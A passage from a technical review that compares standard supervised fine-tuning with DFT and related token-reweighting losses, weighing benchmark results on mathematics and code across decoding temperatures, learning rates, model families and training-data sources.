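The SFT scores are 11 to 16 points higher at the lower temperature, while the DFT scores change by −2 to +6 points. DFT's average lead falls from 14.9 points to 4.4. Averaged over all six mathematics benchmarks in *GFT*, DFT leads SFT by about three points for each model. These numbers come from different groups, whose training runs and prompts may also differ, so temperature may not account for the whole change. But this pattern and the small gap that Hu and colleagues found at temperature 0.7 are both what the concentration explanation predicts.

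A better comparison would decode the same trained models in different ways. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, came close to this. They trained models with SFT, DFT and their own method, InfoSFT, which gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability and almost none to very unlikely ones. On the Qwen2.5-Math models, SFT did worse than DFT on single answers sampled at temperature 0.7. They also used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token and so has no random slips. The greedy scores, averaged over three seeds, were:

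| Model and benchmark | Before | SFT | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 33.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC | 34.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 52.8 | 53.4 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 39.8 | 39.9 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 15.5 | 27.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AMC | 0.9 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 13.2 |

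SFT beats DFT in five of the six rows. The 1.5B model is the most informative case because Sabbaghi and colleagues used the same amount of data and the same learning rate as Wu and colleagues. On MATH500, DFT led by 21 points in the original experiment at temperature 1.0, but here it trails by 2.4. The AMC differences are less reliable because each of the test's 83 problems is worth 1.2 points.

Sabbaghi and colleagues write that SFT outperforms DFT at greedy decoding, but in their own table the 7B model scores 12 points higher on MATH500 with DFT. Errors from random sampling can't explain a gap under greedy decoding, so DFT sometimes improves the model's most likely answer as well.

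The InfoSFT column is also evidence that training on unlikely tokens does some harm. Like DFT, InfoSFT gives these tokens almost no weight, and it beats SFT in every row under greedy decoding, so the noise explanation seems partly right. DFT may lose some of the benefit because it keeps raising the probability of tokens that are already very likely, which InfoSFT stops doing.

### Does DFT let a model solve more problems?

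If DFT improves reasoning in a strong sense, a model trained with it should be able to solve problems it couldn't before. Pass@16 is a rough test of this, and *PriFT* reports it alongside average@16 for models trained with the original recipe.

| Model | Measure | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average@16 | 20.95 | 23.54 | 35.89 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pass@16 | 64.12 | 55.52 | 53.86 |
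| Qwen3-8B-Base | Average@16 | 29.87 | 23.22 | 36.36 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pass@16 | 66.40 | 55.03 | 57.41 |

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DFT raises average accuracy by 15 points but lowers pass@16 by 10 points. On AIME 2024, the original model solves 12 of the 30 problems at least once in 16 tries, and the DFT model solves 4. DFT makes the model much more reliable on the problems it can solve, but reduces the number it can solve. Standard SFT lowers pass@16 by about as much, with little or no gain in reliability.

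Pass@16 is an imperfect measure of reasoning because it checks only final answers, so a model that gives many different answers will sometimes be right by luck. Some of the original models' advantage may come from lucky guesses, but these seem unlikely to account for eight AIME problems, since AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Other measurements also indicate that DFT narrows the output. *PriFT* found that after DFT a large fraction of tokens had near-zero entropy, and that DFT's pass@k was strong for small k but levelled off sooner than that of other methods. Sabbaghi and colleagues also saw entropy fall towards zero under DFT, while it stayed high under SFT. With eight samples at temperature 0.7, their SFT models beat the DFT models in five of six comparisons. The largest gap was on Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 57.4% of MATH500 problems after SFT and 29.6% after DFT. InfoSFT's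 entropy did not collapse, and on the Qwen models its pass@k was higher than that of SFT and DFT for every k from 1 to 64.

One variant in *PriFT* helps separate the two explanations. It computes DFT's weights once, from the original model, which breaks the feedback loop. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat DFT on both average@16 (39.65) and pass@16 (68.62). In the "so" and "therefore" example, if the original model already matched the 60/40 split, the fixed weights would move it to about 69/31 and stop there, the same sharpening that temperature 0.5 would give. So giving unlikely tokens less weight doesn't require the near-total concentration that DFT produces.

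However, higher entropy isn't valuable in itself. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) added an entropy bonus on every token to the standard loss. Entropy rose, but pass@32 did not improve. Extra randomness helps only if it leads to different solutions that work, and some of the entropy that SFT preserves probably just causes errors.

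### How much of the gain is answer format?

The base models' low scores may exaggerate how much they learn from any fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues gave every model its default chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, and did not test others. A base model may handle these markers badly, keep writing after it has answered, or put its answer where the grading software doesn't find it, and each of these would count as a mathematical failure.

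In *GFT*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 24.55% on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables, before fine-tuning. Standard SFT on NuminaMath-CoT raised this to 79.34%, and DFT raised it to 82.08%. GRPO, which learns from the model's own answers, reached 76.94%. The 7B model scored 85.32% without fine-tuning. Competition problems seem unlikely to improve a model's table reading enough to explain the 55-point gain from standard SFT, so much of the smaller model's gain probably comes from learning how to respond.

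The greedy scores support the same conclusion. The 1.5B base model scored 33.2% on MATH500 with greedy decoding, barely above the 31.66% that Wu and colleagues measured at temperature 1.0, so random sampling errors can't be its main problem. Yet it solved 77.5% of the same problems at least once in eight tries. Something regularly kept it from giving answers it could produce, and format is a plausible cause.

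Learning the format affects the comparison with the base model more than the comparison between SFT and DFT. Both losses train on the same demonstrations, so both can teach the same format. However, DFT gives almost no weight to tokens that the model assigns very low probability, so it may fail to teach a format that depends on them. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DeepSeek-R1 solutions that put the reasoning between special "think" tags. Greedy accuracy on AMC rose from 43.7% to 52.4% after two passes of SFT but fell to 38.1% with DFT, and the DFT model did not learn the format.

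### Which model is the better start for reinforcement learning?

A narrow output distribution is a particular problem if RL comes next. GRPO learns nothing from a group of sampled answers that are all right or all wrong, and a model that gives nearly the same answer every time will produce more of these groups.

*PriFT* tested this by running the RL method DAPO on SFT and DFT models with identical settings. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks.

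| Model | Starting point | Average@16 before RL | Average@16 after RL | Pass@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT | 17.8 | 32.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DFT | 31.4 | 35.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 23.2 | 42.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 59.4 |

RL adds 14 to 20 points to the SFT models but only three or four to the DFT models, so DFT's lead of about 13 points shrinks to three on the smaller model and becomes a three-point deficit on the larger one. RL apparently supplies much of the same sharpening as DFT, and SFT models have more left to sharpen. This agrees with the *SED-SFT* result that RL brought DFT models no further improvement. However, the comparison covers only two models, and DFT still came out ahead on one of them.

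More evidence that breadth matters comes from methods that give up some single-answer accuracy to get it. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, fine-tuned OLMo-3 7B while skipping the training examples on which its loss had fallen the most. This is almost the opposite of DFT, because it shifts training from what the model has learned to what it has yet to learn. Compared with standard SFT, TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of 18 combinations of training data and benchmark, by as much as 16.8 points, but its effect on pass@1 was mixed.

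Malladi and colleagues then ran GRPO on five pairs of these models. Afterwards, the *TailSFT* model had the higher pass@1 in every pair, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the three pairs trained on code, it had started with the lower pass@1. For example, one *TailSFT* model went from 1.7 points behind on the programming benchmark MBPP+ to 3.9 points ahead. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes another method with the same tradeoff on code. It lowers pass@1 on every dataset but raises the chance of success over about a hundred tries.

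None of these experiments with broader models includes DFT, so they support the mechanism but don't measure how much harm DFT does. They also don't make standard SFT a good starting point. In *GFT*, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse with SFT followed by GRPO than with GRPO alone. But pass@1 before RL is clearly a poor way to choose a starting model. A developer planning to use RL should compare candidates by pass@k, with k close to the number of answers RL will sample per question, or preferably by running a short stage of RL on each.

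## Do the gains hold across learning rates, model families and starting checkpoints?

DFT beat standard SFT on mathematics at every learning rate and on every base model that Wu and colleagues tested, including Llama and DeepSeekMath models. The starting checkpoint and the source of the training solutions seem to matter more. When training starts from an instruct model, DFT has mostly matched or trailed SFT. It also did far worse than SFT in an experiment that trained a base model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

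### Sweeps with one learning rate for both losses

DFT scored higher than SFT at all four learning rates that Wu and colleagues tried with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴). They ran this test to check whether the 13.5-point gap arose because the main experiment's rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, happened to suit DFT better. Both losses did best at the two middle rates and noticeably worse at the other two. The paper plots these scores without listing them, so it is hard to tell how much the gap varied.

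If DFT wins at all four learning rates, it would still win with the best of the four chosen separately for each loss. A lower rate is unlikely to help SFT catch up, because its score was already falling at 10⁻⁵. But the sweep covers only one small model, one dataset and one sampling temperature (1.0, where DFT's advantage is largest).

Wu and colleagues also varied the batch size from 32 to 256 and found no consistent effect on either loss. With 100,000 examples, the number of updates fell from about 3,100 to about 390 as the batch size grew, so neither loss seems sensitive to the number of updates within that range.

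In Hu and colleagues' rerun, DFT led by only 2.1 points on the 7B model. Wu and colleagues' sweeps suggest that neither the lower learning rate nor the smaller batch size in that rerun explains the small lead on its own. The lower sampling temperature and different prompt format are likelier causes, although the sweeps used the 1.5B model, and the 7B model could respond differently.

Li and colleagues tried eight learning rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³, with one model per task type. They saw no notable change in performance between 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁴, so they mostly kept the rate fixed after that. This is hard to reconcile with the drops that Wu and colleagues saw at 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, both within that range. I put more weight on Wu and colleagues' sweep because it compares the two losses directly at each rate.

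### Does reweighting require a different learning rate?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards On-Policy SFT* that using one learning rate for every method is unfair. For example, they say that multiplying every token's loss by 2 is roughly equivalent to doubling the learning rate. DFT multiplies losses by numbers below 1, so by the same logic it would train at a lower effective rate than SFT.

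The example is right for plain gradient descent, where each parameter changes by the learning rate times its gradient. But it doesn't work for AdamW, the optimizer that both Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues used. For a parameter θ with gradient g, AdamW makes three updates at each step (leaving out a correction that matters mainly early in training):

1. m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
2. v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
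3. θ ← θ − η(m/(√v + ε) + λθ)

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, and β₁ and β₂ control how slowly they change. The learning rate is η, λ controls how much the weights shrink at each step, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling the loss doubles both m and √v, so their ratio stays the same. The shrinking term doesn't depend on the gradient.

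The constant ε matters only when gradients are extremely small. It is commonly set to 10⁻⁸. If the whole gradient of a 1.5-billion-parameter model has length 1, the gradient for a single parameter is typically about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2,600 times ε.

Gradient clipping is a partial exception. Many training setups scale down any gradient whose length exceeds a cap, often 1. With a larger loss, gradients exceed the cap more often, which reduces the influence of batches with unusually large gradients. DFT tends to produce smaller gradients than SFT, so clipping would affect it less often. This changes the relative influence of batches, which isn't equivalent to changing the learning rate.

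AdamW also can't cancel DFT's change in which tokens dominate the gradient, and this change could raise or lower the best learning rate. The magnitude of m/√v is near 1 when successive batches push a parameter in the same direction, and near 0 when the directions vary. If unlikely tokens mostly add noise, giving them less weight would make DFT's gradients more consistent, so the model would move further at the same η and might need a lower rate. But if updates on unlikely tokens harm the model most, SFT might need the lower rate.

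Zhang and colleagues are right to tune each method separately, even though their example doesn't show why. In the one setting Wu and colleagues checked, the same two learning rates worked best for both losses, so the mismatch there was probably small.

### What happens when each loss gets its own rate?

Zhang and colleagues trained both Qwen2.5-Math models on NuminaMath. They tuned the learning rate for each method, with what they describe as equal effort, but do not list the rates they tried. They kept the other settings fixed and sampled 16 answers per problem at temperature 0.3. The table compares the original results with averages calculated from their scores on the same five benchmarks.

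| Model | SFT, original | DFT, original | SFT, tuned | DFT, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.0 | 31.6 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 23.6 | 37.2 | 29.2 | 35.1 |

DFT's lead falls from 13.6 points to 2.0 on the smaller model and from 13.5 to 5.9 on the larger one. Most of the change comes from SFT, which scores 12.0 and 5.6 points higher than in the original experiment, while DFT's scores differ by at most about two points. The two papers share a senior author, Xu Yang, so a poor implementation of DFT is unlikely to explain the smaller lead.

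The temperature also fell from 1.0 to 0.3, and that alone could explain most of the smaller gap, rather than tuning. Lower temperatures help SFT much more than DFT, and Sabbaghi and colleagues found no DFT advantage on the 1.5B model under greedy decoding, even with the original learning rate for both losses. Measuring the effect of tuning would require evaluating the same tuned models at temperature 1.0 as well.

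The search may also have missed good learning rates for SFT. After tuning, the 7B model scores slightly lower with SFT than the 1.5B model does, although it scored higher before fine-tuning in Wu and colleagues' evaluation. A limit set by NuminaMath's solutions seems unlikely to explain this, because DFT uses the same solutions and scores three points higher with the 7B model than with the 1.5B model. For the 7B model at this temperature, 5.9 points is probably best treated as a rough upper estimate of the gap.

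Sharing a learning rate could sometimes hurt DFT instead. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B at 10⁻⁵, half the rate that Wu and colleagues used for the same model. Their DFT model scored 15.5% on MATH500 with greedy decoding, while Wu and colleagues' scored 27.4% at temperature 1.0. Sampling at that temperature should lower accuracy, so temperature doesn't explain the gap. The lower learning rate may have made DFT's updates too weak to teach the answer format well, since DFT already gives unlikely tokens so little weight. But differences in evaluation probably matter too, because Sabbaghi and colleagues also got a lower DFT score for the 1.5B Qwen model, which both groups trained at the same rate.

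### Llama, DeepSeekMath and OLMo

DFT also outperforms standard fine-tuning outside the Qwen family, but by a smaller margin. Wu and colleagues tested three non-Qwen base models with their NuminaMath recipe, and Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on two of them with the equivalent −p objective. The scores are averages over five benchmarks at temperature 1.0.

| Model | Source | Before | SFT | DFT or −p | Gap |
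|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Wu and colleagues | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Wu and colleagues | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Li and colleagues | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Wu and colleagues | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Li and colleagues | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 | 8.0 |

The reruns agree closely, so the gaps on the two larger models are unlikely to come from a lucky training run. The gap on LLaMA-3.2-3B is close to the one-point allowance for variation between runs suggested earlier. But Wu and colleagues also trained this model with LoRA, and DFT again had a small lead, 4.63 to 2.56, which makes the first one more convincing.

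These models start with very low scores, so percentage-point gaps understate DFT's effect. Odds, the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, give a fairer comparison, because doubling the odds adds fewer points for a model that solves 9% of problems than for one that solves 44%. On Math500, switching from SFT to DFT multiplied the odds by 1.5 to 1.9 for the Llama and DeepSeekMath models across the two papers, and by 1.8 to 2.5 for the Qwen2.5-Math models. By this measure, DFT still helps the Qwen models somewhat more, but the families look much more alike.

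In Wu and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave no correct answers out of 480 on AIME 2024 after SFT and two after DFT, so most of the evidence for Llama comes from the easier benchmarks.

The Llama result also depends on decoding. Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that DFT beat SFT on Llama at temperature 1.0, but Sabbaghi and colleagues found that SFT beat DFT on Llama-3.1-8B with greedy decoding. The first two results therefore don't show that DFT is the better choice for Llama in general.

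One-Token Rollout, a related method, gives some indirect evidence from another model family. Ming and colleagues trained OLMo-3 7B with the full version of the method, including its penalty for mismatches, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a temperature of 0.7. The model averaged 40.0 on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.1 for SFT. The method also beat SFT by 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 on Qwen3-8B. These small leads suggest that giving unlikely tokens less weight can help at a learning rate well below the original one.

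### Could benchmark contamination explain the Qwen results?

Qwen2.5-Math had extensive pretraining on mathematical text, which raises the concern that DFT works only on models with unusually strong mathematical knowledge. The pretraining data may also have been contaminated with the test problems or their solutions.

Mathematical pretraining alone doesn't distinguish Qwen from the other models. Li and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath also had specialized mathematical pretraining, and that about 25% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were related to mathematics. They also measured the mean probability each model assigned to the tokens of the NuminaMath solutions before fine-tuning, which was between 0.76 and 0.81 for LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeekMath-7B and both Qwen2.5-Math models. All four models therefore predicted the style of the training solutions about equally well, although they differed greatly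 in their ability to produce correct ones.

Contamination is harder to rule out. Qwen2.5-Math came out in September 2024, when all five benchmarks were already public. SFT and DFT start from the same model, so contamination would not automatically favour either. But it could favour DFT if the model had partly memorized a solution. For example, if the model reproduced the memorized answer in 30% of samples at temperature 1.0, DFT could raise that to 90% by concentrating probability on the most likely continuations, without improving the model's reasoning.

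AIME 2025 offers a partial test because it took place after Qwen2.5 was released. In Ming and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-3B scored 7.30% on AIME 2024 and 1.65% on AIME 2025 after SFT, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.54% and 5.00%. OLMo-3, which came out after both exams, did better on the 2025 one. One would expect this pattern if Qwen2.5 had seen the 2024 problems, but each exam has so few problems that a handful that happened to suit one model could also produce it.

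However, contamination doesn't seem to explain One-Token Rollout's advantage over SFT in these experiments. On AIME 2025, it gave 6 more correct answers out of 480 than SFT for Qwen2.5-3B and 9 more for Qwen2.5-7B. On AIME 2024, it gave 2 more for the 3B model and 1 fewer for the 7B model. If memorized solutions explained the advantage, it should be larger on the older exam. These differences are too small to settle the question, and One-Token Rollout isn't quite the same method as DFT.

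The Llama and DeepSeekMath results are better evidence that DFT's gain doesn't depend on something peculiar to Qwen. They don't rule out contamination in general, because Math500 is drawn from MATH problems that have been public since 2021, and any of these models might have seen them. A convincing test would compare SFT and DFT on a large set of problems written after the base model's release.

### Starting from instruct and reasoning models

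A base model often has trouble with the answer format and makes many sampling errors. An instruct model's earlier training has already reduced both problems, so DFT should improve it less.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with three 7B models: the Qwen2.5 base model, its instruct version, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They fine-tuned each on DeepMath, a collection of problems with verified solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and again tuned the learning rate for each method. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks at temperature 0.3.

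| Starting model | Before | SFT | DFT | SFT on adapted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 34.1 | 24.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42.9 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.1 | 46.5 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

On the instruct and reasoning models, SFT and DFT score almost the same, and both make the models worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that changing the loss isn't enough when the training solutions differ too much from what the model would write, so they change the solutions.

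For each problem, the model first writes its own answer, which is kept if it is correct. Otherwise, hinted decoding generates a new one. This technique runs the same model with two prompts, one of which includes the reference solution, and mixes the two sets of next-token probabilities. Where the prediction made with the reference solution is confident, it dominates the mixture. Where it is uncertain, the mixture leans towards what the model would have written without the reference. The resulting solutions keep most of the model's usual style but are more often correct.

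Standard SFT on these adapted solutions improved all three models. The instruct model scored 5.8 points higher than with SFT on the original solutions, while switching the loss to DFT made no difference. Using the adapted solutions took about 140 GPU-hours for the instruct model, compared with 33 for ordinary SFT. Zhang and colleagues left out benchmarks on which fewer than two offline RL methods had produced stable gains, which may make the RL methods look better than they are but doesn't obviously favour SFT or DFT.

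The paper's appendix reports a second set of scores for the instruct model that are much lower, averaging 20.2 for SFT and 16.8 for DFT. Sampling noise can't explain the discrepancy, because the paper reports a variance below 0.05 for its evaluations. In both sets of scores, fine-tuning harms the model and DFT gives no benefit, but the size of the harm is unclear.

The learning-rate search is another problem. Fine-tuning at a rate close to zero would leave a model almost unchanged, so a wide enough search should find a setting that scores about as well as the starting model. Yet DFT scored 8 points below the base model, and training with either loss gave scores well below the instruct model's. Either the search didn't include low enough rates, or Zhang and colleagues chose the rate using something other than these scores. The results therefore describe what happens when a developer trains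 hard enough to change the model substantially, and they may overstate the damage from a more cautious run.

Their explanation also doesn't fully account for the reasoning model's result. This model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so more solutions from the same source should not be very unfamiliar, but training on them still lowered its score by nearly three points. Differences in length or format might be part of the reason.

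Most other experiments on instruct models also found that DFT did worse than SFT, including two on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* and one by Sabbaghi and colleagues using DeepSeek-R1 solutions. The exception is *SED-SFT*, where DFT clearly beat SFT on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Instruct models differ in how much mathematical training they have had, and the small Llama model may still have had more sampling errors for DFT to remove, though this is only a guess. DFT's lead on base models clearly does not reliably predict how it will do on an instruct model.

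### Does the source of the solutions change the result?

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B's performance collapsed below its starting level after DFT, whereas *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* found DFT ahead by about 7 to 11 points on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 solutions and a lower temperature, while the other paper used NuminaMath solutions and a temperature of 1.0. The lower temperature could explain why Zhang and colleagues found no DFT advantage, but it can't easily explain why DFT made the model worse. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions are a more likely cause, since DFT gives little weight to the unlikely tokens that make a new style of reasoning different.

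However, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions from the same source, and DFT beat SFT by nine points. They may have cut off many longer solutions, and they used a specialized mathematics model at a higher temperature. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so the two experiments don't show that DFT generally fails on DeepSeek-R1 solutions.

Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *The Quality-Utility Paradox*. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 NuminaMath problems eight times each and kept about 34,000 that it solved at least once. They then prepared four sets of solutions to these problems and trained the model on each set with each of the two losses, following Wu and colleagues' recipe. A separate reward model scored the quality of the solutions. On average, those that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch scored highest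 and the Qwen model's own scored lowest.

| Training solutions | SFT | DFT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original NuminaMath solutions | 16.72 | 31.28 | 14.6 |
| The model's own correct solutions | 22.74 | 37.06 | 14.3 |
| The model's own solutions, repaired by GPT-5.2 | 19.60 | 34.06 | 14.5 |
| Written from scratch by GPT-5.2 | 23.26 | 30.02 | 6.8 |

The first row is another close rerun of the original experiment, with almost the same gap. DFT's lead also stays at about 14 points when the model learns from its own solutions, with or without repairs, but halves when it learns from solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote independently. Compared with the original NuminaMath solutions, the GPT-5.2 solutions raise the SFT score by 6.5 points but slightly lower the DFT score. This would be expected if SFT can learn more than DFT from good solutions that the model would be unlikely to write itself.

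The choice of loss also changes which data look best. In Qian and colleagues' results, the model's own solutions are the most useful under DFT, despite their low reward scores, but the GPT-5.2 solutions are half a point ahead under SFT. The paper nevertheless concludes that the model's own solutions are the most useful under both losses. A developer who compared datasets using one loss could make a poor choice for the other.

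The paper describes these scores as averages over 16 answers per problem, but every AMC and AIME score is a whole-number multiple of one problem's share of the test, which suggests only one answer per problem. If so, random sampling could give each five-benchmark average a standard error of up to about two points. The score gaps between loss functions are much larger than that, but the half-point difference between datasets under SFT is too small to interpret.

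Qian and colleagues also varied the learning rate and batch size for DFT. When the model trained on its own solutions, raising the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ increased the score by 3.2 points at a batch size of 128 and by 1.6 at 256. When it trained on solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, the same change lowered the score by 2.6 and 3.6 points. Each difference is about the size of the sampling error, but for each dataset the direction is the same at both batch sizes. If the pattern is real, the best learning rate for DFT depends on how closely the training solutions resemble the model's own, so a rate chosen on one dataset may work poorly on another.

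## Does rescaling help on code and instruction following?

On code, DFT has usually beaten standard SFT when training started from a base model, by one to five points in most comparisons. It did worse than SFT on average in two experiments that appear to have started from instruct models. There is far less evidence on instruction following and tool use. In the main chat experiment, SFT did better with a small model and DFT did better with a larger one. SFT scored highest in a small test of tool use.

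### Two results on the same code model

Wu et al. and Li et al. both trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on code, but on very different data. Wu et al. took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts with several scored responses each, and kept the highest-scoring response to each. Li et al. used Magicoder-OSS-Instruct, which contains 75,000 coding problems with solutions.

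Both groups tested their models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The model writes each function from a description, and its score is the percentage that pass a set of tests.

| Training data | Before | SFT | DFT or −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 54.9 | 67.7 |
| Magicoder | 61.6 | 80.4 | 83.5 |

DFT beats SFT by 12.8 points when trained on UltraFeedback and by 3.1 when trained on Magicoder. Most of the UltraFeedback gap comes from SFT lowering the base model's score by 7.3 points, while DFT raised it by 5.5. With Magicoder, both methods improved on the base model, SFT by 18.8 points and DFT by 21.9.

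The data therefore mattered much more than the loss. SFT on Magicoder beats DFT on UltraFeedback by 12.7 points. The comparison is imperfect because Magicoder has more than seven times as many examples and the two groups' settings may have differed in other ways. But a developer with suitable coding data should expect a gain closer to the 3.1-point one than to the 12.8-point one.

Even the 3.1-point gain is uncertain because it amounts to only five of the 164 problems. If two equally good models get different results on 30 of those problems, chance alone will typically make their totals differ by five or six.

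The −p model also leads on Li and colleagues' other tests, but by different margins. MBPP is another set of simple Python problems, and MBPP+ runs more thorough tests on the same problems. The −p model leads SFT by 83.1 to 78.8 on MBPP but only by 69.0 to 68.3 on MBPP+. If both tests use the current set of 378 problems, the lead shrinks from 16 problems to three, so most of the net gain came from programs that failed the stricter tests. On HumanEval+, the stricter version of HumanEval, the lead instead grows to 4.3 points. Averaged over all four tests, −p scores 77.8 and SFT scores 74.7.

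### Where SFT lost ground on UltraFeedback

Wu and colleagues also used MultiPL-E, which translates the HumanEval problems into other programming languages. The scores for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were:

| Language | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 63.41 | 54.88 | 67.68 |
| Bash | 39.24 | 33.54 | 48.73 |
| C# | 59.49 | 60.76 | 65.19 |
| Java | 53.16 | 51.27 | 54.43 |
| C++ | 63.98 | 64.60 | 67.70 |
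| TypeScript | 62.89 | 68.55 | 70.44 |
| PHP | 59.01 | 62.11 | 60.87 |
| JavaScript | 60.87 | 65.22 | 63.35 |

SFT lowered the Python score by 8.5 points but raised the TypeScript score by 5.7 and the JavaScript score by 4.4. The problems are nearly the same in every language, so a model that solves more of them in TypeScript presumably hasn't lost the ability to solve them. The training may have changed how the model formats its Python answers, for example by making it add explanations that the grading software handles badly. Wu and colleagues don't test this, so it is a guess.

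DFT's lead over SFT varies widely by language. It is 12.8 points on Python and 15.2 on Bash, but averages only 1.6 across the other six languages, and SFT is ahead on two of those, PHP and JavaScript. The Python result also adds little to the HumanEval result, because the two cover essentially the same problems.

The two smaller models in this experiment had less dramatic results:

| Model | Benchmark | Before | SFT | DFT |
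|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | HumanEval | 43.3 | 41.5 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MultiPL-E average | 40.05 | 39.10 | 41.84 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | HumanEval | 52.4 | 51.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | MultiPL-E average | 48.39 | 50.52 | 53.16 |

DFT leads in every row, by 2.6 to 4.9 points. But across the three models and eight individual languages, SFT beats DFT in seven of 24 comparisons, including JavaScript on every model. On Qwen2.5-3B, DFT also left the TypeScript and JavaScript scores lower than before training.

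### Three more base models

For *InfoSFT*, Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback, but kept only about 12,000 code-related examples. They used LoRA with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and averaged their scores over three seeds, which makes them somewhat more reliable than scores from a single run.

| Model | Measure | Before | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | HumanEval | 40.9 | 43.0 | 46.7 |
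| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MultiPL-E average | 26.0 | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | HumanEval pass@8 | 56.7 | 58.8 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 65.2 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MultiPL-E average | 30.2 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval pass@8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 38.4 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MultiPL-E average | 31.0 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
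| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval pass@8 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 54.4 |

SFT improved HumanEval on all three models here, so SFT on UltraFeedback doesn't always hurt code performance. Choosing code-related examples and training more gently may both have helped. DFT beats this stronger SFT baseline on HumanEval by 3.7, 3.0 and 0.9 points, close to what Li and colleagues found with Magicoder. Its lead on MultiPL-E for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is larger, at 6.8 points, partly because SFT again fell below the base model.

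Across these results and those of Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues, DFT scored higher than SFT on HumanEval in all seven comparisons that started from base models. Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, but DFT would be unlikely to lead in all seven if the two losses were equally good. Six of the seven used UltraFeedback, though, so a quirk of that dataset could have affected all six.

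These results are also harder to attribute to random sampling than the mathematics results. Sabbaghi and colleagues appear to have used greedy decoding for the single-answer HumanEval scores. DFT won all three HumanEval comparisons, whereas SFT won five of six greedy comparisons in their mathematics experiments with the same three base models. If the HumanEval decoding was greedy, DFT must have improved the model's most likely program, rather than just reducing sampling errors. The mathematics and code models also differed in training data, learning rate and number of trainable parameters, so the contrast may not come from the change of task.

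With eight attempts per problem, DFT is effectively tied with SFT on the 1.5B model and scores lower on the other two. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scores 11.9 points below SFT and 11.6 below the untrained model. *PriFT* and others found the same narrowing in mathematics, but it could matter more on code. A developer can run several candidate programs against tests and keep one that passes, so success within eight attempts often reflects practical use better than success on the first.

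### DFT loses its lead on instruct models

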